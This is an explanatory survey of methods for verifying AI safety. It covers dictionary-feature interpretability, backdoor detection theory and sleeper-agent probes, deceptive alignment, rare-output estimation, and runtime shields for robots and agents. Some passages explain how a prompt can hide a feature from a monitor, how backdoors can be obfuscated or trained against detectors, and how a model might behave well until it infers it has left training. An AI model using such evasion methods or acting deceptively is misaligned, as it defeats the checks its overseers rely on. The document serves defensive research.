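Training dictionaries on a single domain helps only partly. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compares general dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B with ones trained only on clinical text. The clinical dictionaries left a smaller error, but a larger fraction of it was nonlinear. A developer who cares about one domain might accept that tradeoff, but showing that a mechanism is absent from the whole model requires covering every domain.

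### Features that fail to fire

Templeton and colleagues mainly checked whether text that activates a feature matches the feature's label. They had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, rate about a thousand such pieces of text, and found that strong activations nearly always matched. They had more difficulty measuring how reliably a feature fires when its concept is present. The argument from absence depends heavily on that reliability, since an inactive deception feature is reassuring only if deception would have activated it.

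Absorption, the problem with the "starts with S" unit described earlier, is one way for this to go wrong, and feature splitting is a related one. Engels and colleagues note that a larger dictionary adds some features the smaller one lacked and divides others into finer versions. One "deception" feature might become separate features for bluffing, fraud and white lies, and an even larger dictionary might divide fraud again. There is no obvious size at which to stop, so two teams could produce different lists for the same model. An inspector who traced three deception features and found them harmless would not know whether there was a fourth.

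Superposition can also hide a feature that the dictionary contains. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses the simplest case, in which two features share a single dimension. Suppose the model stores them as h = f₁ − f₂, and one unit outputs ReLU(h) while the other outputs ReLU(−h). When only the first feature is present, with f₁ = 1, the units output 1 and 0, which is correct. When both are present at full strength, h is 0 and both units output 0.

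If each feature appears independently on 1% of inputs, both appear together on 1 input in 10,000. The units are therefore very accurate on average, and the unexplained share of the features' variation approaches zero as the features become rarer. But a user who wants to hide the first feature can write a prompt that makes the second appear too. The effect would be less extreme in real layers, which have thousands of dimensions and usually only partial overlaps. Even so, average accuracy would still be a poor guide to the worst case.

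Even ordinary rewording can make an active feature inactive. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied TopK autoencoders, which keep the k highest-scoring features on each token and set the rest to zero. They measured how often features active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase. In GPT-2, as they scaled the dictionary from 3,072 to 12,288 features and raised k along with it, the rate fell from 65.0% to 58.5% for rare features and from 99.8% to 95.6% for common ones.

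They then varied width and k separately. Width made almost no difference, while raising k did most of the damage:

| Features kept per token (k) | Rare features that survive a paraphrase | Texts with a near-tie at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 64.5% | 10% |
| 64 | 59.1% | 27% |
| 128 | 49.7% | 54% |

Rare features often barely make the top k. As k grows, the scores around the cutoff get closer together, so a small change in wording can push a rare feature out even though the evidence for it is still there. Reconstruction improved over the same range, and the squared error at the largest width fell from 1.35 to 0.89. A developer who chose the autoencoder with the best reconstruction would have picked one of the least reliable for rare features.

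Some of these losses are harmless, because a feature that tracks a particular phrase ought to switch off when the phrase changes. But "rare" here means active between 0.5% and 5% of the time. A feature for a specific weapon would be far rarer, and Huang and colleagues left such features out of their averages because they had too few examples. They also trained autoencoders to keep a text's active features ranked above their closest competitors on the paraphrase. This raised survival by 8.83 percentage points with little effect on reconstruction, but the gain is smaller than the 14.8 points lost between k = 32 and k = 128.

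### Labels that match by chance

Among tens of thousands of features, some will match almost any label by chance. If someone tests 32,768 features for a link with deception, and each unlinked feature has a 1% chance of passing, about 330 will pass even if none are linked.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) used a standard statistical method to control for this in Pythia-70M, a small research model. The method creates a decoy for each feature that has the same correlations with the other features but adds no information about the label. A classifier then receives both features and decoys, and a feature passes only if the classifier relies on it more than on its decoy by a set margin. The margin is chosen so that, on average, at most 10% of the features that pass are false discoveries.

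Of the 512 most active features, 129 passed a test based on whether film reviews were positive or negative. Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations, but that holds at most for this one task. A feature that detects French text, for example, should fail a sentiment test even if it is real.

The method also limits how many of the selected features are false, but when the goal is to show that a feature is absent, failing to select a real one is the more important error. Starting with the 512 most active features makes this error more likely, because it removes rare features before the test begins.

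High scores for a whole dictionary are also weak evidence that it has found the model's own features. Shi and colleagues cite experiments in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations, so some of those evaluations must be measuring something else.

### Behaviour that bypasses the list

Even if the list were complete and every label correct, a dangerous behaviour might still use only features that nobody would flag. Templeton and colleagues point out that a model without a feature for New York City could represent it by combining "large non-capital city" with "in New York state". Similarly, a model might represent a plan to mislead someone by combining features for what the person believes, what is true and what would finish the task. None of these features is suspicious alone, and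 a list of 12 million features has about 72 trillion pairs to check.

It's also hard to tell which features the model is using. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a sentence to complete about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The feature for his team, the Los Angeles Lakers, was the 70th most active, but it was among the five whose removal changed the answer most. Only three of the ten most active features were also among the ten most influential. Shi and colleagues note more generally that a feature can have an accurate description and play no part in the model's computation.

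Removing the features that influence a behaviour may not eliminate it. *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (2026) reports that suppressed behaviour could return while its features were still held down, through the part of the activations that the autoencoder leaves unexplained. So a model may be able to produce a behaviour without a feature that is proven to affect it.

### Models with cleaner units

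Much of this criticism applies to sparse autoencoders, which try to recover features after training has mixed them together. A natural response is to train a model whose units each represent a single feature from the start.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, did this with a five-layer language model trained on simple children's stories. Each layer has 8,192 neurons in its MLP, but only the eight most active can fire on any token, which pushes each neuron to specialise. They measured how interpretable the neurons were by having GPT-4o-mini describe each one from the texts that activated it most, then use only that description to judge which of 20 new texts would activate it. GPT-4o-mini was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the neurons of an ordinary model that predicted text about equally well, and 50% for guessing.

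The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons per layer as the ordinary one to reach similar performance. This may be acceptable, since most of the neurons are inactive at any moment. Across the 35 models that Korznikov and colleagues trained, making the layers about 2.3 times wider could offset a cut from 64 active neurons to eight.

Because this model's true units are known, it is also an unusually fair test of sparse autoencoders. Korznikov and colleagues trained one on the output of the middle layer, with the correct number of features and the correct number active at a time. It explained more than 96% of the variation, yet the average similarity between a true neuron's direction and the autoencoder's closest feature was only 0.465, where 1 is a perfect match. A transcoder, which learns to predict a layer's output from its input, reached 0.709. Low reconstruction error is therefore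 weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features, even under ideal conditions.

Clean units also make circuits small. After the words "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 98%. When Korznikov and colleagues switched off every MLP neuron except 11, "eat" kept about 95% of that probability. In 14 of 15 further examples, they found a similarly faithful circuit of at most 50 neurons, and the median size was 12. But when they switched off only the 11 neurons in the first example, "eat" kept a fifth of its original probability. The 11 neurons explain the prediction well, but some of the ability to make it lies in other parts of the model.

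Another reply is that ordinary neurons may be easier to interpret than researchers assumed. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for small groups of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, a normal model with 8 billion parameters. They recorded which neurons most influenced the next token on 10 million prompts, grouped the ones that repeatedly appeared together, and tested the groups on another 10 million prompts. A group passed the test on a prompt if removing the group changed the model's prediction, and removing the other MLP neurons in the same layers instead largely preserved the prediction.

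One group of six neurons makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Those six and four others were enough to stand in for all 86,016 MLP neurons in their layers. The four others rank among the most influential neurons on more than a fifth of all prompts. Shilov and colleagues found thousands of other groups, mostly for common phrases, formatting, grammar and similar tasks. Some are for arithmetic or copying from earlier text.

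With groups of up to 128 neurons, at least one layer's contribution could be explained on 10.3% of the test prompts, against 3% for randomly shuffled groups. The contributions of at least 12 layers could be explained on 3.3% of the prompts. This is impressive for an unsupervised method, but on about nine prompts in ten, no layer's contribution could be explained. The method also analyzes only the last token of each prompt, so it misses computations spread over several tokens.

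The "an" group shows why it's difficult to rule out a mechanism by deleting parts of a model. Removing any one of the six neurons made almost no difference, even the one that produced most of the effect on its own, because the others compensated. An inspector who tested neurons one at a time would have concluded that none mattered. Shilov and colleagues state that failing to find a group does not show that the model lacks such a mechanism.

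### From a legible model to a certificate

Suppose a future model had units as clean as the sparse transformer's, and good descriptions of all of them. An inspector would then have the list Olah hoped for, but would still need to show that no combination of its entries is dangerous. The small story model's 40,960 MLP neurons can form more than 10⁴⁶ groups of 12. That is too many to check individually, so the inspector would have to rule out whole classes of circuits with a proof about the weights.

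Sparsity should make such proofs easier. Let neuron i have an input direction kᵢ and an output direction vᵢ, and let d be a direction in the layer's output that someone considers dangerous. Normalisation keeps the length of the layer's input below some limit R, so by simple geometry the neuron's activation is at most R‖kᵢ‖. Since only eight neurons can fire, the layer's total push towards d is at most

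8 × R × (the largest value of ‖kᵢ‖ · |vᵢ·d| among the neurons)

This bound holds for every possible text, and anyone can compute it from the weights. Without the limit on active neurons, it would have to allow for all 8,192 firing at once, which could make it about a thousand times looser. Korznikov and colleagues did not attempt such proofs. A bound for the whole model would also have to cover attention, which is not sparse in their design, and the interactions between layers that make the bounds in compact proofs so loose.

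Choosing d is also difficult. A direction that makes the model more likely to write "eat" is easy to identify, but lying has no single direction in the output, because whether a sentence is a lie depends on what the model represents as true and on the conversation so far. Olah suggested that people may care mainly about deliberate failures, but said it was very unclear how to define these formally. Without a definition, the inspector would have no precise claim to prove, even with a complete and perfectly labelled list of features.

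## Hidden backdoors: searching the model or checking each input

A backdoor is easier to define than a lie. A backdoored model answers like some original model except on its triggers. Someone who suspects a backdoor can attempt either of two tasks:

- **Static detection:** given only the model, decide whether it has a backdoor.
- **Runtime detection:** given the model and the input it has just received, decide whether that input is a trigger.

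Runtime detection has to be repeated for every input, but it has the large advantage that the defender sees the trigger when an attacker uses it. The attacker can keep the trigger secret for years, but has to include it in an input to activate the backdoor.

### Searching the model

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient examination of a model can find certain backdoors, even with full access to its weights. A reliable certifier would therefore also have to reject clean models of the same kind, because it couldn't tell them from backdoored ones.

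The models in that proof are much simpler than language models, and most real attackers are probably less careful. Searches do find ordinary backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that flagged 36 of 41 language models with fixed-output backdoors and none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 20%. The scanner mainly looks for fixed triggers and may miss ones that vary or depend on context.

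Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, searched the weights for backdoors without running the model. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models, the highest-ranked token in the vocabulary was part of the trigger. Khilar also tested eight models trained with a penalty that works against the method. The trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places the method scans, but other tokens could outscore it overall. An attacker who knows how a search works can train against it, so an unsuccessful search is weak evidence that a model is clean.

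A runtime defence may stop a backdoor that a search of the model cannot find. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a defence that adds random noise to each input and averages the model's answers, which can cancel the effect of a trigger that differs only slightly from an ordinary input. The defender has to know roughly how large that difference is, and an attacker who knows what noise to expect can design a trigger that still works.

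Researchers have also trained probes on "sleeper agents", models they had deliberately given a backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that these probes detected when a model was about to misbehave, ranking a bad case above a harmless one more than 99% of the time. Some did so without any training examples that contained the trigger. These were controlled experiments, and a monitor that ranks cases well can still have poor recall at a strict alarm threshold, as one of Gao's did.

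### A game between an attacker and a defender

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) defined runtime detection as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* to find out when it is possible in general. They did this work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that takes a mostly theoretical approach to AI alignment. The game uses functions that output 0 or 1, all from some class F, such as all neural networks of a certain size.

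1. The attacker chooses how likely each input is, and picks an original function f from F.
2. A referee draws the trigger x\* at random from those inputs.
3. The attacker sees x\* and picks a backdoored function f\* from F. It must disagree with f on x\*, but on no more than a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The referee tosses a coin, and gives the defender either f with a new random input or f\* with x\*. The defender can read the full description of the function and run it on random inputs.
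5. The defender accepts or rejects. Accepting the clean pair wins, and so does rejecting the backdoored one.

A defender who guesses wins half the time. Christiano and colleagues call F defendable, for a given ε and confidence, if a single defense strategy wins with at least that confidence against every attacker, including one who knows the strategy. This standard is demanding, but a 99% chance of winning still allows a false-positive rate of up to 2%, which would be far too high for a monitor that screens mostly harmless traffic.

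The trigger has to be random because otherwise the attacker could swap the roles of the two functions. Suppose F contains the functions that answer 1 on exactly one input. An attacker who knew x\* from the start could choose an original that answers 1 only on x\*, and a "backdoored" function that answers 1 only on some other random input. Either way, the defender would receive a function that answers 1 on one random input, paired with an unrelated random input, and could do no better than chance at telling the two cases apart. Drawing x\* after the attacker has committed to f, but before the attacker picks f\*, prevents this.

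### Defence by voting

If the defender has unlimited computing time, the result depends on the VC dimension of F, a measure of the class's flexibility. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which functions in F can produce every possible combination of answers. For example, the class of functions that answer 1 for all numbers above some cutoff and 0 for all others has a VC dimension of 1, because no such function can answer 1 on a smaller number and 0 on a larger one. For neural networks, the VC dimension is similar to the number of parameters.

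Write V for the VC dimension. Christiano and colleagues proved that the defender's best chance of winning is roughly

1 − c × V × ε

for some constant c, and never less than 1/2. The defender wins reliably when ε is much smaller than 1/V. In other words, defence works if the backdoor affects a small enough share of inputs for a class of that flexibility.

For example, suppose the inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 10,000, all equally likely. F contains every function that outputs 1 from some cutoff upwards, with at most one exception, so its VC dimension is 3. The original function outputs 1 from 5,000 upwards. The referee draws 7,300 as the trigger, and the attacker makes it the exception, so f\* outputs 0 there. The two functions differ on one input in 10,000, so ε is 0.0001.

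The defender receives f\* and 7,300, without knowing whether this is the backdoored pair. The defender runs f\* on 2,000 random inputs and fits a new function to the outputs. There is an 18% chance that the sample includes 7,300, in which case the new function may copy the backdoor. Otherwise, f\* returns 1 on every sampled number near 7,300, so the new function also returns 1 on 7,300. But f\* returns 0 there, and the defender counts the mismatch as a vote to reject.

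A single vote could be wrong 18% of the time. If the defender repeats the procedure with 15 separate samples and takes the majority, the chance of missing the backdoor falls to about 0.2%. False alarms are also rare, because with the clean function and a random input, the majority would be wrong only for a few numbers right next to 5,000, where the samples may not determine the exact cutoff.

A larger sample shows more of the original function but is also more likely to contain the trigger. To balance these effects, the proof uses about 1/(5ε) examples, which is 2,000 here. If F contained every possible function on these inputs, V would be 10,000, and the defender could only guess the right answer on 7,300, because the answers on other numbers would give no information about it.

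For a neural network, the same strategy means training new models on the outputs of the suspect one and flagging any input on which most of them disagree with it. This would take a great deal of computation, because the version of the proof with a practical running time uses votes from more than 900 newly trained models for 99% confidence. The defender could, however, use the same models to check many inputs.

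### When the defender has limited time

The general proof uses a learning method that takes exponential time. The defender can replace it with a fast one if F is efficiently learnable, meaning that some algorithm can find a nearly correct function from random examples in polynomial time. Christiano and colleagues show that every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable.

A class of functions can be defendable without being efficiently learnable. One example is a large collection of unrelated random functions. No algorithm can efficiently learn one of them from examples, but any two disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no valid f\* to choose. Even if F also allows each function one explicit exception, the defender can find the exception in the function's description and check whether the current input matches it.

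That check fails when the attacker can hide the exception. Christiano and colleagues proved that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which are about as expressive as neural networks, is not efficiently defendable. Their attacker starts with a function whose answers look random, so the answers on other inputs don't help predict the answer on x\*. The attacker then changes that one answer and scrambles the circuit so that reading it doesn't reveal where the change is. A defender with limited time can do only negligibly better than guessing, so in the worst case runtime detection can be as hopeless as static detection.

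This attacker has to write the function directly, but many attackers can only poison the training data, by adding examples in which the trigger gets a bad response. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that a backdoor planted only through the labels of such examples cannot have this kind of protection. If the training procedure can teach the model which inputs are triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure to learn the rule. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and stayed hidden from the defender. However, the defender needs the labelled examples, which a company might collect after an attack but would not have before the first one.

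### Checking how the model reached its answer

For decision trees, defence takes much less work than learning. A decision tree reads one bit of the input at a time and follows the matching branch until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. When all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to run the tree once and check how deep the leaf is.

Suppose each tree has at most 1,000 leaves and ε is 2⁻⁶⁰. If x\* reaches a leaf at depth a in f and one at depth b in f\*, the two trees disagree on every input that matches x\* on the bits tested along either path. These inputs make up at least 2⁻⁽ᵃ⁺ᵇ⁾ of all inputs, so a + b must be at least 60, and at least one of the two leaves must be 30 or more levels deep.

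If no path tests the same bit twice, a random input reaches a given leaf at depth 30 with probability 2⁻³⁰, or about one in a billion. With 1,000 leaves, the chance of reaching any leaf at depth 30 or more is at most about one in a million. The referee drew x\* at random after the attacker chose f, so a deep leaf reached by x\* is almost certainly in f\*. If the defender rejects whenever the leaf is at depth 30 or more, the false-alarm rate and the miss rate are each at most about one in a million.

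Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it uses the way the function computed its answer. Like a runtime feature monitor, it looks for a part of the computation that should rarely be active. But a backdoor doesn't have to use rarely active parts. The paper gives an example, found by Thomas Read, of two logical formulas that disagree on a single input. Written in the obvious way, the second formula has a component that is almost never active on random inputs. Read rewrote it so that every gate receives each combination of input values at least one time in eight. A monitor checking individual gates for unusual activity would then miss the trigger. The defender might be able to rewrite the formula before monitoring it, but nobody has shown how to do this in general.

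### Models that behave well only in training

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) studies backdoors mainly because of deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model behaves well during training so that it can act differently later. In ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, the original function represents a reliably cooperative model, and the backdoored function represents a deceptive one. The trigger is any input that convinces the deceptive model that it is no longer in training. The training process takes the place of a human attacker.

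The voting result seems encouraging at first, because voting works when ε is small, and ε probably is small. If the deceptive model differed from the cooperative one on much more than 1/V of the training inputs, the bad behaviour would probably show up in training, and further training would remove it.

However, voting works because random samples tend to miss a randomly chosen trigger, whereas a deceptive model's trigger depends on the model's reasoning about its situation. The new models might also become deceptive for the same reasons as the first and vote with it. ARC concludes that this defence probably exploits a flaw in the analogy and would not transfer well.

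A mechanistic defence might do better. If a monitor could recognise the computation a model uses to conclude that it is no longer in training, the trigger's origin would not matter. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hoped to generalise this idea as "mechanistic anomaly detection", which would flag an output that looks good but arose for unusual reasons. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher writes that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that work on it is mostly on hold.

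The analogy may also be too pessimistic, because a developer can watch the whole training process, while the defender in the game sees only the finished function. In the circuit example, detection would be easy for a defender who had the secret key used to build f\*. Records of how a model learned its behaviour might help a developer in a similar way.

### Estimating rare outputs before release

ARC now concentrates on a claim that lies between a certificate and a monitor's claim:

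> On inputs drawn from this distribution, M acts with probability about q.

The claim comes from the model before release, like a certificate, but it can fail under distribution shift because it depends on a population of inputs, as a monitor's recall does. It also allows some harm. If a model answers a billion requests a day and q is one in a billion, M will act about once a day.

Testing can't establish such small probabilities. If 100,000 random inputs produce no harmful output, a developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that q is below about 3 in 100,000. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves well until it infers that the year is 2032. Testers could change the dates on news articles, but a capable model might detect other details that don't fit. An estimator that examines the model's internals wouldn't need a convincing article. If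 three neurons each responded to a different clue, the estimator could determine that all three firing together would cause the bad behaviour, even if nobody had found an input that makes all three fire.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* shows how many samples this could save. If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. About 3 million samples are enough to estimate the three probabilities separately, whereas observing the catastrophe directly would take around 10¹⁸. But if the conditions are not independent, for example because one trigger makes all three true, the real probability could be as high as one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

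*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested several methods for estimating such probabilities on transformers with one to four layers. A stand-in for catastrophe occurred when the model ranked a particular token, such as "tree", as the most likely next one. The chosen tokens ranked first with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and each method could use about as much computation as 100,000 runs of the model. The best methods searched for inputs that made the token more likely, then corrected their estimates for the effect of the search. A method that split the model's final activations into two parts and recombined them across samples did less well but still beat plain sampling.

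*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) introduces a newer method that estimates a rare event's probability in stages. A probability of one in a billion, for example, is the product of nine probabilities of one in ten, each of which is easy to estimate. At every stage, the method keeps the activations closest to producing the target token and generates new ones near them. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, it beat the strongest earlier method on one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on two-layer models. When underestimates counted much more, the older recombination method could do better because it tends to overestimate. A developer deciding whether to release a model might prefer that bias, since an underestimate could hide a real danger.

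*Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the Alignment Research Center's latest result (May 2026), describes an algorithm that starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates, without running the model, how the averages, spreads and correlations of the activations change from layer to layer. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. It did even better on rare events. With the computation needed for N samples, it sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30% of the true value, while N samples would usually contain no such event.

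These networks were untrained, with random weights. Training creates structure that the algorithm does not track, and the accompanying paper, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), suggests that handling trained networks will probably require access to the training history. Hilton explains that an estimator may need outside advice pointing to a backdoor, since there may be no efficient way to detect one from the weights. Without that advice, estimating a backdoor's probability faces the same difficulty as static detection. ARC hopes to produce the advice during training, using an amount of compute comparable to that of the training itself.

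Other researchers try to avoid the problem by extrapolating from behaviour. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts*, a 2026 forum post, proposes measuring failures in altered versions of a model that fail more often, then extending the trend to the real one. The method applies to any pass-or-fail test, but the trend is empirical and may not hold elsewhere. A backdoor that none of the test inputs triggers could easily make the prediction wrong.

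Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, gives the organisation about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. In *Returning to ARC*, he argues that every behaviour of a neural network probably has an explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding that explanation will be about as easy as training the network. For now, he writes, nobody can predict from GPT-5.6's internal workings how often it will solve simple maths problems, so the only way to find out is to run it.

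## Robots: proving part of the behaviour and monitoring the rest

Aircraft engineers also work with components whose behaviour they can't fully predict, such as autopilots that keep learning in flight. They can still limit what the aircraft does by having a simpler, certified system take over when the component misbehaves. A runtime monitor can then support a guarantee, but only because engineers prove several things before the first flight.

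### A simple monitor with a safe fallback

Engineers call this pattern the Simplex architecture. A complex, unverified controller normally runs the machine. If a monitor detects that the machine is getting too close to danger, a switch hands control to a simpler controller known to be safe. *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, traces the name to a 1998 paper and credits the computer scientist Lui Sha with the idea of "using simplicity to control complexity".

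The US Air Force's F-16s carry a system of this kind to prevent crashes into the ground. Its unverified controller is the human pilot, who may faint or become disoriented and whose behaviour does not need to be proven safe. When impact is imminent, an autopilot takes over, steers clear of the terrain and then returns control to the pilot.

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) applies the pattern mainly to drones. Engineers must still certify the monitor, the switch, the fallback controller and a component that checks incoming data. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that these parts need the same level of assurance as the function they protect. If an autopilot failure could destroy the aircraft, the monitor has to meet the strictest requirements, but it is simple enough to do so. Engineers can then update the autopilot without repeating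 most of the certification.

The guarantee holds only under certain operating conditions. Engineers work out where the monitor will reliably detect misbehaviour and where a fallback will reliably keep the aircraft safe. The standard allows the system to operate only where both are true.

The standard also requires designers to account for every delay between a sensor reading and a completed recovery. Suppose a drone flies at 20 metres per second towards a boundary it must not cross, and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 40 metres to stop. If detection and switching take half a second, it travels another 10 metres first, so the monitor must act at least 50 metres from the boundary. A wider margin is safer but causes more false alarms, and the standard advises designers to specify an acceptable rate.

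*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes filters that intervene more gently, adjusting the controller's commands just enough to keep the machine safe. Researchers often use "shield" for a mechanism that blocks or replaces unsafe actions before the machine carries them out.

### Certifying most of a robot's inputs

A shield that checks every action can slow a robot down, and the actions it substitutes may be bad for the task. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) therefore tried to prove in advance where a robot needs no shield. Their robots use foundation models, large pretrained networks that engineers adapt to many tasks. These models can interpret camera images and written instructions but are far too large to verify.

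Corsi and colleagues divided the robot's software into two parts. A large controller, containing the foundation model, condenses the image and the instruction into a list of 12 to 128 numbers, each between −1 and 1. A small network with two layers of 32 units combines this list with readings from safety sensors and chooses the action.

The safety rules involve only the sensor readings and the action. For example, an indoor robot measures distances along 11 laser rays and must not drive forward when the middle rays detect an obstacle within 0.2 metres. The proof has to cover every list of numbers that the controller could send. Where the proof succeeds, even a hallucination in the foundation model can't make the small network break the rule.

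Before deployment, a verifier divides the small network's possible inputs into a certified region, where it has proved that the network follows the rules, and an uncertified region, where it has not. In the certified region, the robot carries out the network's action directly. In the uncertified region, a shield checks the action and replaces it if it would break a rule. Verification took 23 seconds to 55 minutes per task, and engineers need to do it only once.

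| Simulated task | Certified share of inputs | Steps overridden | Violation rate without and with shield | Success rate without and with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple 2D arena | 99.4% | 0.09% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% |
| Indoor, custom controller | 78.9% | 0.12% | 1.3% / 0% | 73.1% / 71.3% |
| Indoor, off-the-shelf model | 91.2% | 1.13% | 2.7% / 0% | 80.1% / 68.2% |
| Outdoor | 82.7% | 0.74% | 1.6% / 0% | 89.6% / 87.2% |

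The shield eliminated violations in all the simulations, usually with only a small drop in performance. The exception was the off-the-shelf model, whose success rate fell by about 12 percentage points. An override rate of 1.13% would mean five or six overrides in an attempt that lasted 500 steps. The off-the-shelf model needed about nine times as many overrides as the custom controller, even though its certified region was larger. The size of the region matters less than how often the robot leaves it and then chooses an unsafe action.

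The certificate is also weaker than a strict proof, because the verifier relies on sampling. Its target was 99.99% confidence that violations make up at most 0.5% of the certified region's volume. A robot doesn't visit all inputs equally often, so the bound on how often it breaks a rule is

violation rate ≤ 0.5% × d × (certified share of inputs)

Here d is the ratio of how often the robot visits its most common inputs to how often it would if it visited all inputs equally. If d were 1, the bound for the custom indoor controller would be about 0.4%. But if each of the 11 laser readings stayed within half its range, d would be at least 2¹¹, or 2,048, and the bound would exceed 100%. The zeros in the table are good test results, but the guarantee doesn't imply them. A shield that checked every action would avoid this gap, and the rules here are simple enough that this is practical. Selective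 shielding is more useful when each check takes a lot of computation.

Corsi and colleagues also tested a physical robot. It never collided in 18 runs with the shield, but collided in 27.8% of runs without it. The success rate was 61.1% either way. Eighteen runs are too few to rule out a true collision rate of up to about 15% with the shield. In one failure, the position tracker gave the wrong location, but the robot still avoided obstacles because its shield used only the laser. But the software treats a missing laser reading as three metres of open space, so the shield would not detect an obstacle that returned no signal.

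### Checking a certificate during operation

Sometimes engineers have a candidate proof of safety but can't verify it everywhere. In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) check the relevant part of such a proof while the system runs.

Their proofs use a barrier function, which assigns a number B to every state of the system. For a car approaching a wall at speed v, with distance s left and maximum braking a, a suitable choice is

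B = s − v²/(2a)

This is the remaining distance minus the stopping distance. While B is at least zero, the car can still stop. In general, a valid barrier function has to meet three conditions:

- B is at least zero in every starting state.
- B is below zero in every unsafe state.
- The controller never lets B fall from zero or above to below zero.

Together, these conditions imply that the system never reaches an unsafe state. For complicated systems, engineers train a neural network to compute B, but training doesn't guarantee that the network meets the conditions.

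Checking them everywhere quickly becomes impractical. If six numbers describe the state and a verifier tries 100 values of each, it has 10¹² points to check, while a single path through those states might need only about 100. Nobody knows the path in advance, but over a few seconds there are only so many places the system can go. The monitor therefore repeats these steps as the system runs:

1. It calculates a region containing every state the system could reach within a fixed look-ahead time, given the limits on its controls.
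2. If the region contains no unsafe state, the monitor needs no further check.
3. Otherwise, it finds where B reaches zero between the current state and the unsafe one, and verifies the certificate on the parts of that boundary inside the region.
4. If any part fails, it triggers the fail-safe.

The third step is fast because the same neurons are on throughout each part, so checking each one requires only a set of linear inequalities. The monitor needs a model of how the system moves but no access to the controller.

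Henzinger and colleagues also proved how far ahead the monitor must look. If it observes the system every ε seconds, finishes each check within ε seconds, and has to give h seconds' warning, it must look h + 2ε seconds ahead. With observations every 0.1 seconds and a fail-safe that takes 5 seconds, that is 5.2 seconds. Whenever it raises no alarm, this monitor, unlike an ordinary one, proves that the certificate holds along the system's path for the next h seconds, provided the model of the system's motion is right.

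The test case was a simulated satellite approaching another while staying within a safe region. A static verifier proved two small barrier networks valid in 50 and 253 seconds. It found a fault in a network with 16 layers after six seconds, but timed out after two hours on one with eight layers. The monitor found faults in both larger networks. For the 16-layer network, it found violations in 5 of 323 runs when predicting 4 seconds ahead and in 181 when predicting 20 seconds ahead. These are violations of the certificate, and a satellite with a faulty certificate may still be flying safely, so some warnings could be unnecessary.

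The checks took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, well within the 100 milliseconds available. But the guarantee requires every check to finish on time. Henzinger and colleagues warn that checks can take longer near the boundary, where there may be many parts to verify, and that a fail-safe triggered there may act too late.

### Whether language models meet the conditions

In all these systems, the guarantee depends on a precise definition of danger, a state the monitor can observe, a fallback known to be safe, and enough time to switch to it. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes adapting such methods to language models as an open question. The answer depends largely on what the model is doing.

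Danger can be defined precisely for some actions by AI agents. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) describes an agent's situation with a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether it is in a protected directory or has made an irreversible change. For each combination of facts, a shield lists the permitted types of action, which always include halting and handing control to a human.

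Baheri and Wei use logs of earlier runs to estimate how often each action leads to each outcome. They then assume the worst probabilities consistent with the logs and the worst choices the model could make. This gives an upper limit on the chance of harm within a fixed number of steps for any model behind the shield. They tested seven controllers, six of them built on open-weight language models, and saw no unsafe outcomes in 1,050 runs.

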